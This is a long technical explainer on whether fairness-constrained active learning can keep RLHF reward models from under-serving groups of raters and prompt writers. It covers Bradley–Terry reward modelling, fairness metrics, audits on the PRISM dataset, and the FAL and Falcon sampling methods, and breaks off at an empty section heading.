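# Fairness-constrained sampling of human preference data: can it stop reward models from under-representing groups of raters and prompt writers?

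## How do human comparisons become a reward model, and where can a group drop out?

Fairness-constrained sampling is a way of choosing which examples people should label when there is only enough money to label some of them. The choice depends on how much a label would improve the model and how the model treats different groups. Researchers developed the method for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories such as "will repay the loan" and "will not". Using it for language models is a newer proposal. Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, but the people who make those choices and the people who write the questions are usually unrepresentative of the public.

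The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to represent how much people would like that answer. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. According to Lambert, it mostly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People can be expected to differ on these.

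### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. This comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. These three items don't record who the rater was or why they chose that answer. A pooled reward model is fitted to everyone's comparisons together, with no input for the rater's identity.

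Raters often rank several answers at once. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes raters ranking between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. (This is worth remembering when a dataset's size comes as a number of comparisons, since 36 of them may be one person's view of one prompt.)

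The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a growing gap takes it towards 0 or 1. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

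$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers Ramaphosa is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The rater did prefer it, so the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater had chosen Zuma, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the correction to the score difference would have been nearly three times as large, in the opposite direction.

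Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimisation algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so raters had no chance to catch the error if the reward model's scores did not reflect what some group wanted.

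Many experiments skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO applies the same logistic loss to the language model $\pi$ itself, replacing the reward with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. Each training step makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

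### Reward differences, not reward levels

Add 5 to both scores in the South African example. The answers now score 7 and 6, the difference is still 1, and the predicted probability is still 0.73. The same holds for any amount that depends only on the prompt. Let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$ for an arbitrary function $f$. Then

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + f(x) - r(x,y_l) - f(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

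Every comparison in the dataset has the same likelihood under both reward functions, so we cannot tell them apart by collecting more such comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues show that both functions also lead to the same optimal language model, so $f$ is harmless for training.

Average reward scores can mislead when used to compare groups. Suppose a reward model's scores average 3 on English prompts and 1 on Swahili prompts. This gap is not evidence that the model undervalues answers to Swahili speakers, because subtracting 2 from every English score would fit the human comparisons exactly as well. A meaningful test is whether the model puts answers in the right order as often in Swahili as in English.

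*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. Comparing an answer to prompt $x$ with an answer to prompt $x'$ would involve $f(x) - f(x')$, so enough of these comparisons would determine the levels, up to one constant for the whole model. But standard preference data pair answers to the same prompt, which leaves the levels undetermined.

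### Choosing what to label

Active learning uses the current model to guide the choice of what people label next. One trains a model on a few labels, computes an acquisition score for every unlabelled item, sends the highest-scoring items to raters, retrains the model, and repeats the process.

The simplest version is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items whose labels the current model predicts least confidently. For a two-way prediction with probability $p$, the usual measure is the entropy

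$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy is 1 at $p = 0.5$, about 0.84 at $p = 0.73$ and about 0.29 at $p = 0.95$. A pair of answers at 0.5 would therefore go to raters before the South African pair, and a pair at 0.95 would go much later. Another option is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which studies models that grade the steps of a solution, combined entropy with this measure and found that the two complement each other.

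Neither measure guarantees better results. The original version of RLHF selected comparisons by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed on them. Its inventors found that this worsened performance on some tasks, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025).

### Measures of equal treatment

Uncertainty sampling does not use group membership. Adding a fairness condition requires a measure of how differently the model treats groups, and most such measures come from classification. Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the true label, $S$ is the group, and 1 is the favourable outcome.

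- Demographic parity: both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate. $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)$
- Equalised odds: the rates match among people who share the same true label. $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=y)$ for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$
- Equal error rates: the model is wrong equally often in both groups. $e_0 = e_1$, where $e_g = P(\hat{Y}\neq Y \mid S=g)$
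- Worst-group performance: the accuracy for whichever group has the lowest. $\min_g P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid S=g)$

Trained models rarely satisfy the equalities exactly, so researchers report the gap between the two sides. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for demographic parity and equalised odds. Worst-group performance can also be measured by loss, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trains a model to minimise the highest average loss of any group.

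The choice of measure matters a good deal when a group has little data. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen naturally when one group has few or no training examples. A model can therefore satisfy demographic parity even when it has the problem that extra sampling ought to fix. Equal error rates have a different weakness, because a model that is right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other can reach parity by dropping to 70% for both, without helping either group. Worst-group performance would stay at 70%, so using it as the measure would not reward the drop.

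### Three ways to go missing

A group can be absent from preference data because its members do not rate answers, because its prompts are not in the pool, or because raters are not offered any answer the group would have chosen. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is old, but it describes raters and prompts with unusual candor, and companies publish little about their current practice.

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. It wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, yet its selection criteria included how often a candidate agreed with OpenAI's own researchers. The evidence that this screened out dissent is weak, since the selected raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate set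 who had not taken the screening test agreed slightly more, about 77%. A more lasting problem is that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, to save money, so the data could not show where raters disagreed.

The prompts came mainly from customers trying out OpenAI's models through a web interface. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist, and OpenAI employees had supplied the first names on it. Over 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI told raters to skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear and generally to skip those they lacked the expertise to judge, although they sometimes used a translation service for other languages. A community's prompts can therefore be dropped after collection because raters don't understand them. If the prompts are kept, the raters are outsiders who have to guess what the writer wanted. It therefore helps to distinguish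 rater groups (people who share a recorded characteristic such as age or country) from prompt communities (people whose prompts share a language, dialect, subject or purpose).

The candidate answers are the easiest of the three to overlook. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the language model that supplies the candidates produces only secular replies, a religious rater will have to choose between two of those. The label will count as religious representation but carry no information about whether the rater prefers a religious reply to a secular one.

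Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, and put the same 60 everyday prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers clustered around secular and self-expressive values, a region that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. In sets of four answers sampled in the usual way, an answer expressing traditional values turned up 15% of the time on average, and one expressing "survival" values (an emphasis on economic and physical security) 30% of the time. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the answers, with 80–91% accuracy on answers of known type. The skew was also milder in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved the other way. The gap is still large,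 and recruiting more raters would not narrow it. Asking a single model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

### Too little data, or real disagreement

A reward model can serve a group badly for two different reasons. One is data scarcity, which means that the training data contain too few of the group's labels or prompts for the model to predict the group's choices well. Scarcity is normal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements to represent billions of users. Better sampling can in principle fix scarcity, because each well-chosen label from the group brings the model closer to what the group wants.

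Preference conflict means that groups prefer different answers to the same prompt, so no single ranking suits them all. Extra labels from a smaller group then move the pooled score towards that group and away from the other. Sampling can therefore change which group loses out, but it cannot satisfy both. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that RLHF with a single reward cannot align a language model with diverse preferences, and illustrates this with a case in which the trained model reflects only the majority's preferences.

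Pooled data make it hard to tell an even split between groups from general indifference. *RewardUQ* (2026) spells out the assumption behind this confusion, which is that there is one fixed reward function and all the randomness lies in the rater's choice. Under that assumption, two groups with firm and opposite views look the same as raters choosing at random. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. This goes too far for the Bradley–Terry model, since unanimous choices drive the fitted difference up and an even split holds it near zero.

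A pair of answers that splits two equally represented groups will stay near $p = 0.5$ however many labels it receives. Uncertainty sampling based on entropy will therefore keep ranking the pair near the top and spending money on labels that cannot settle the question. The spread among several models' predictions should shrink as labels accumulate, so it is a better sign than entropy that labels are scarce.

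Raters who choose different answers may still find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of picking a winner. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two of the answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia. The study was small and trained no reward model. It also assigned raters to prompts at random instead of by ethnic group or region, so it does not measure conflict between groups. But it suggests that a forced choice between two answers will sometimes record disagreement among people who would accept either.

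## Do reward models serve some groups worse, and is missing data the reason?

Answering either question requires knowing who supplied the comparisons, and developers publish little about that. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) uses ten questions to review the public documentation of six families of language models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). Developers mostly explain what they ask raters to do, but disclose much less about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. They give few details of how they choose prompts. The survey covers documentation up to September 2025 and criticises recent releases in particular for their lack of transparency. Developers also increasingly rely on comparisons judged by a language model, which have no human raters to group.

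Public datasets rarely supply the missing data. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) lists five prominent ones that do not identify individual raters, including the Helpful and Harmless and WebGPT datasets. Without identifiers, nobody can calculate a reward model's accuracy for each rater, let alone for each group.

### What PRISM records

PRISM is the main exception. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and other characteristics. Participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, usually two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every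 answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous ID links each score to the participant's survey answers.

Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though not perfectly. All participants spoke English and came from the crowdwork platform Prolific, and the sample as a whole still leans white, Western and educated.

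PRISM participants rated answers to their own prompts, and their choice of topics depended partly on who they were. Kirk and colleagues estimated how much each identity group's topics differed from a baseline group's, controlling for conversation type. About 11% of these estimates were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. If a reward model does worse for some group in PRISM, it may be predicting the group's tastes poorly or handling its topics poorly. Some topics were shared across groups, though. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?", and people's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

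### How often do reward models agree with each group?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM to test nine reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They turned each participant's scores into pairs of answers and counted how often the reward model put a pair in the participant's order. If $\alpha(s)$ is this agreement rate for group $s$, the gap for an attribute such as religion is

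$$\Delta = \max_{s,t}\,|\alpha(s) - \alpha(t)|.$$

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the gap measures how accurately a model predicts people's choices and does not depend on reward levels. The table shows the gap's range across the nine models and the size of the smallest group used to compute it.

| Attribute | Gap, in percentage points | People in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
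| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 3 (Sikh) |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 5 (basic) |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 8 (Indigenous) |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 43 (Middle East) |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 21 (widowed) |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 3 (some primary school) |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 20 (non-binary) |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 95 (65 and over) |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 43 (unemployed, not seeking work) |

The three attributes with the largest gaps all include a group of eight people or fewer. These gaps may partly reflect chance, because each is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, and small groups tend to have the most extreme rates by chance. The three Sikh participants, for example, supplied roughly 140 pairs. If a model agreed with everyone exactly 65% of the time, the rate measured on 140 independent pairs would still typically be off by about 4 points. Pairs from three people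 are far from independent, so the error is probably larger.

Location is better evidence, because its smallest group has 43 people and the differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine models. The test treats every pair as independent, so its p-values are probably too small, but some are as low as $10^{-20}$. Many reward models probably predict choices several points less accurately for people in some parts of the world, though we can't determine from this design whether tastes or topics are responsible.

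Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of raters explains the pattern, but they have no data on who the raters were. Their closest evidence comes from two reward models built on the same Mistral language model but trained on different preference data, which had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points. The choice of preference data therefore probably matters, but the two datasets differ in much more than their raters.

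*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) avoids the problem of differing prompts by using the same 493 questions for every group. The questions came from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Seven reward models scored each possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages, which also removes any constant added to all of a question's scores, and measured how closely the percentages matched each group's actual answers. How close the match was depended more on the reward model than on the group. But the models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and they best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

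Some of this could have a less worrying explanation. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers will give them nearly equal percentages, which will be closest to those of the most internally divided group. Several such models would rank the groups alike without favouring anyone's opinions. Elle's measure also concerns a group's overall spread of opinion, so it doesn't show how often a model would predict one member's choice.

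### Gaps in average scores

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested eight reward models and found that all of them scored some groups higher than others. The groups were eight academic fields, standing in for occupations. For each field, they collected 2,000 papers from arXiv, a repository of research papers, and turned each title into a prompt asking for an abstract. The reward models then scored the paper's real abstract as the answer. Song and colleagues argue that, because experts wrote all the abstracts, a fair reward model should give every field the same average score. Depending on the model, between 23 and 26 of the 28 possible pairs of fields had significantly different scores.

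This experiment collected no choices from raters, and each field had its own prompts. A gap between physics and economics is therefore no more informative than a gap between average scores on English and Swahili prompts.

Another problem is that the paper's headline measure divides the gap between the highest and lowest field by the model's average score, which has an arbitrary zero point. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67%, but adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9%. One of the eight models scored −112% because its average was negative. Song and colleagues use this measure to conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest. But the top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the second-largest differences of the eight when they compared variation between fields with variation within them.

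Five of the other seven models ranked the fields much as Nemotron did, so the scores aren't random. Something about the texts, perhaps their length or notation, shifts most of these models' scores in the same direction. If a developer discarded training examples below a fixed score, some fields would lose more examples than others, which could do harm. But these differences in score are not evidence that reward models rank answers less accurately for economists than for physicists.

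Li and colleagues also compared average scores, but in a way that avoids this problem. They had language models such as GPT-4o play a member of each group and answer controversial questions in 50 words or fewer, then scored the answers. Every group's answers respond to the same questions, so a difference in averages does show a preference for some answers over others. Answers in a non-religious voice averaged −6.33 and answers in a Muslim voice −7.08. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.75 corresponds to the non-religious answer winning about 68% of the time. However, no Muslim wrote or chose any of the answers, so a low score may reflect a clumsy imitation.

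These invented answers are also the basis of a repair that Li and colleagues call FaRM. It fine-tunes a reward model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1) - r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two groups' answers to question $x$, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\theta_0$ for their original values. The first term pushes the two answers towards equal scores, while the second keeps the model close to where it started. For a reward model based on Llama, the average agreement gap over the nine attributes fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. Its scores on four standard tests of reward models also fell, by between 5 and 11 points.

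FaRM seems to narrow the gap partly by making the reward model worse for groups that it had served well. Li and colleagues report better agreement with the groups that it had served badly, but also a modest fall in overall agreement and possible losses for the well-served groups. They acknowledge that a model giving every answer the same score would minimise the first term of FaRM's objective. FaRM used no new human ratings, so its results can't show whether missing ratings caused the gap.

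### Inequality between individual raters

Averages for demographic groups can hide people whose tastes are unusual within their group. Gowaikar and colleagues therefore calculate a model's error for each person and apply measures that economists use for incomes. If $e_u$ is the error for person $u$, $\bar{e}$ the average error and $n$ the number of people, the Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{u,v} |e_u - e_v|}{2n^2\bar{e}}.$$

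It is 0 when the model is equally wrong about everyone. The Kuznets ratio divides the total error of the worst-served 20% by that of the best-served 20%, though other percentages can be used. The Atkinson index has a parameter that sets the weight given to each end of the distribution. Gowaikar and colleagues also report the largest gap between any two people, which readers can understand without knowing economics but which depends on only those two people.

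Like equality of error rates, the Gini coefficient can improve when people are worse off. Two people with error rates of 10% and 30% have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If both rates rise by 20 points, to 30% and 50%, the coefficient halves to 0.125.

Gowaikar and colleagues did not test language reward models. In one experiment, they used a model to predict how 1,000 people had rated 100 jokes. The worst-served fifth of people had nearly five times the error of the best-served fifth. Everyone had rated all 100 jokes, so unequal amounts of data cannot be the reason. The model predicted the same score for everyone on each joke, but people disagreed about which jokes were funny or used the rating scale differently. The researchers had also picked people with especially varied ratings, which probably widened the gap. A method of rescaling people's ratings lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure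 of inequality, from 0.143 to 0.102, but more than tripled the average error.

### Is missing data the cause?

A direct test of whether missing data is the reason would train the same reward model several times, changing only one rater group's share of the comparisons, and measure the accuracy for that group each time. The audits above test finished models, mostly without knowing who the raters were. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that African American Language is sparse in preference datasets. This scarcity is a plausible cause of the disparities the paper found, but the paper did not test whether it was.

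Kirk and colleagues did vary who was asked, although they didn't train any models. They drew panels of participants, let each panel pick the existing language model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Panels drawn from only one group tended to pick models that suited outsiders less well. In the American sample, panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the population as a whole better than representative panels of the same size did, but left non-white participants worse off. More balanced panels can only help so much, because participants preferred even the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside others.

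In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on why reward models serve minorities worse, though they define minorities by shared preferences rather than demographics. In one of their two datasets, they assigned each user one of five types of preference, including three rare types with 5% of users each. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 79% of the choices of users with common preferences and 31% of the choices of users with rare ones.

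A model that had learned nothing about the minority should score about 50%, the same as guessing. This one scored 31%, so it usually picked the answer these users had rejected. It had learned the majority's ranking and applied it to people who often wanted the opposite, which is a case of preference conflict.

When the model was given information about the rater, its accuracy for the minority rose to 70%. Further training on the minority's comparisons alone raised it to 83%, but accuracy for the majority fell from 78% to 49%, about chance. Zhao and colleagues needed no new comparisons to get these gains. The minority's data was already enough to predict most of its choices, but the majority's data had outweighed it.

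Real demographic groups are unlikely to disagree as sharply as these constructed ones. Li and colleagues measured location gaps of 3 to 8 points, compared with 47 here. People within a country also disagree with each other, so a group's average blends different preferences. Scarce data could explain a larger share of gaps this small, but nobody has shown how much.

### Biases from the pretrained model

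Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a language model already trained on vast amounts of text, and some of the reward model's leanings come from that text rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

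These ten models differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. Any difference within a pair had to come from the starting model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models shrank early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but the two models became close only at roughly 100,000. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

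This is good evidence of cause, but it concerns value-laden words, not rater groups. Christian and colleagues did not measure whether the bias makes a reward model less accurate for people who value relationships over achievement, or the reverse. They trained only small models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, although the difference between the underlying Llama and Gemma language models tended to grow with size. They also used general-purpose comparisons, and comparisons chosen to pit achievement against relationships might correct the bias with far fewer labels.

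Ordinary active learning may not choose such comparisons, because its acquisition scores come from the same biased model. Suppose that after pretraining, a reward model assigns a 95% probability to people preferring one answer, but most members of some group would pick the other. Uncertainty sampling gives that pair low priority for labeling, so raters from the group may never get to correct the model.

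## How does fairness-aware sampling decide what to label?

Ordinary active learning can leave a group's errors uncorrected because its acquisition score takes no account of groups. The simplest remedy is to add fairness to the score, so that an item scores higher if its label should make the model treat groups more equally. Another is to decide what share of the labels each group gets, with less emphasis on which individual items are chosen. Researchers developed both approaches for classifiers, where every item is supposed to have one correct label.

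### Adding fairness to the acquisition score

Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020), in *Fair Active Learning*, proposed the first score of this kind. Their method, FAL, gives each unlabelled item $i$ the score

$$\alpha H_i + (1-\alpha)\big(F - \mathbb{E}[F_i]\big).$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the item, $F$ is the model's current unfairness, and $\mathbb{E}[F_i]$ is its expected unfairness once the item has a label. The developer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $\alpha = 1$ gives plain uncertainty sampling.

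The trouble is that the new unfairness depends on a label that nobody has bought yet. FAL deals with this by trying every possible label. It adds the item to the training data with the label 0, retrains the model and measures its unfairness, then does the same with the label 1. It averages the results, weighting each by the probability that the current model assigns to that label:

$$\mathbb{E}[F_i] = \sum_k P(y_i = k)\,F_{i,k}.$$

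Suppose a model gives favourable predictions to 50% of one group and 30% of another, a gap of 0.20. The budget covers one more label, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. Entropy and unfairness are on different scales, so FAL first rescales each across the pool so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose also that entropies in the pool already run from 0 to 1, and expected falls in the gap run from −0.02 to 0.08.

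| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a favourable label | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gap after retraining, if the label is favourable | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gap after retraining, if it is unfavourable | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Expected gap | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Expected fall in the gap | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Expected fall, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Score at $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.68 | 0.75 |

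FAL would send B for labelling, while uncertainty sampling would choose A. The two items swap places once $\alpha$ rises above about 0.68.

Without the rescaling, A would easily outscore B, by 0.60 to 0.46, because changes in the gap are tiny compared with entropies. With it, the choice between A and B can depend on other items in the pool. If a third item were expected to widen the gap by 0.30, the rescaled falls for A and B would become 0.79 and 0.95, and A would outscore B by 0.92 to 0.81. The same $\alpha$ can therefore trade accuracy against fairness at different rates in different pools. Anahideh and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\alpha$ and lowering it over time, because the label probabilities used to compute $\mathbb{E}[F_i]$ are unreliable while the model has few labels.

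FAL is also slow. With two possible labels and a pool of 3,525 items, it retrains the model 7,050 times to choose a single item. That is feasible for logistic regression, a simple model that trains almost instantly, but not for a reward model with billions of parameters.

The 2021 version of *Fair Active Learning* adds a variant called FAL Nested that needs less computation. It keeps only the items with the highest entropy, say the top 64, and picks the one with the lowest expected unfairness, which takes 128 retrainings. Many items in the paper's data had entropies close to 1, so they were almost equally informative, and choosing among them for fairness reduced accuracy only slightly.

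Another variant, FAL Nested-Append, addresses the problem that the model often assigns a low probability to the labels that would reduce unfairness. For example, if a model wrongly rejects many members of one group, favourable labels for those people would correct it, but these are the labels it predicts are unlikely. When a new label does reduce unfairness, Nested-Append adds a second copy of the item to the training data. (The condition printed in the paper would copy items that increased unfairness, which contradicts the text and is probably a slip.) Copying an item gives it more weight in training, so some of this variant's benefit comes from reweighting rather than from choosing what to label.

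For linear models there is a shortcut that avoids the retraining. If the model's output is $\hat{y} = \theta^\top x$, its covariance with group membership $S$ is

$$\mathrm{cov}(S,\hat{y}) = \theta^\top \mathrm{cov}(S,x).$$

Unfairness therefore comes from features that correlate with the group and have large weights in the model. The shortcut favours items that should weaken the link between those features and the label in the training data. It is orders of magnitude faster than FAL but reduces unfairness less. It also shows that sampling can produce demographic parity (equal rates of favourable predictions across groups) by collecting data that makes a useful feature look less useful than it is.

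Anahideh and colleagues tested these methods on two standard datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task was to predict violent reoffending within two years while treating Black and white defendants alike. Adult contains 1994 US census records, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 while treating men and women alike. They split each dataset at random 30 times, using 60% as the pool and 40% for testing. They started with 6 labels and stopped at a budget of 200. At $\alpha = 0.6$, FAL was much less unfair than ordinary active learning and about as accurate. Nested-Append gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Choosing labels at random or by entropy and then training a classifier on them under a fairness constraint did not reduce unfairness.

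These tests mostly used demographic parity, which is easy to monitor on an unlabelled pool because it depends only on predictions and groups. Equalised odds also depends on the true labels. To use it, FAL needs a randomly chosen labelled set before sampling starts, because the labels it collects later are unrepresentative by design.

### Labels that get set aside

*FALCON* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) targets the gap more directly, by working out which combinations of group and label would narrow it. If women receive fewer favourable predictions than men, demographic parity calls for more women with favourable labels or more men with unfavourable ones. Equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that concerns people whose true label is favourable, calls only for more women with favourable labels. Falcon recalculates these target subgroups as labels come in, because the group that is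 behind can change.

An item's label is unknown until someone provides it, so Falcon requests labels for women and then decides whether to use each one. It adds favourable labels to the training data and postpones using unfavourable ones, which would widen the gap. In one experiment with a budget of 4,000 labels, an early version of the method postponed about 2,900.

Falcon can reduce this waste by choosing women who are likely to have favourable labels. But these are also the women the model already gets right, so their labels teach it little. A woman with a predicted probability of 0.3 would shift the model further if her label turned out to be favourable, but about seven times in ten it won't. Falcon has five settings for how much of this risk to take, with target probabilities from 0.7 down to 0.3, and learns which works best using a multi-armed bandit. This is an algorithm for choosing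 repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, named after slot machines. With $K$ options, it chooses option $j$ with probability

$$p_j = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_j}{\sum_l w_l} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The term $\gamma/K$ ensures that every option can still be chosen. After each batch of labels, Falcon measures how much fairness improved on a separate labelled set. If the improvement is $g$, Falcon multiplies the chosen option's weight $w_j$ by $\exp(\gamma g / (K p_j))$. Dividing by $p_j$ compensates for some options being chosen rarely. Neighbouring risk levels also receive half of the reward, since they probably work about as well. To protect accuracy, Falcon can alternate at random between this procedure and ordinary active learning.

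Tae and colleagues compared Falcon with FAL and also tested Falcon without the bandit. The fairness scores below are 1 minus the gap between groups, so 1 is perfect. One task was to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, with people grouped by gender, and the other was to predict who has a job, with people grouped by disability.

| Task and measure | Before sampling | FAL | Falcon without bandit | Falcon |
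|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute, demographic parity | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.887 | 0.966 |
| Commute, equal opportunity | 0.182 | 0.132 | 0.591 | 0.616 |
| Employment, demographic parity | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| Employment, equal opportunity | 0.165 | 0.192 | 0.900 | 0.901 |

FAL barely helped and sometimes made things worse, even with settings tuned for fairness. Postponing labels accounts for nearly all of Falcon's advantage. When Tae and colleagues added postponement to FAL, its equal opportunity score on the employment task rose from 0.192 to 0.727. The bandit contributed little to the final scores, though it sometimes reached the same fairness with up to 25% fewer labels. Falcon was about eleven times faster than FAL on the commute task.

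Postponement achieves these large gains by selecting training data according to its labels. If half of the borderline women have favourable labels and the model trains only on that half, it will learn to give women like them favourable predictions nearly every time. This can be a reasonable way to reach demographic parity when one distrusts the labels or wants equal rates of favourable predictions regardless of them. It reduced accuracy by up to 12 percentage points across the four datasets. If the labels recorded people's opinions, the same rule would mean collecting a group's answers and training only on those that help meet the parity target.

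### Meeting a fixed target with few labels

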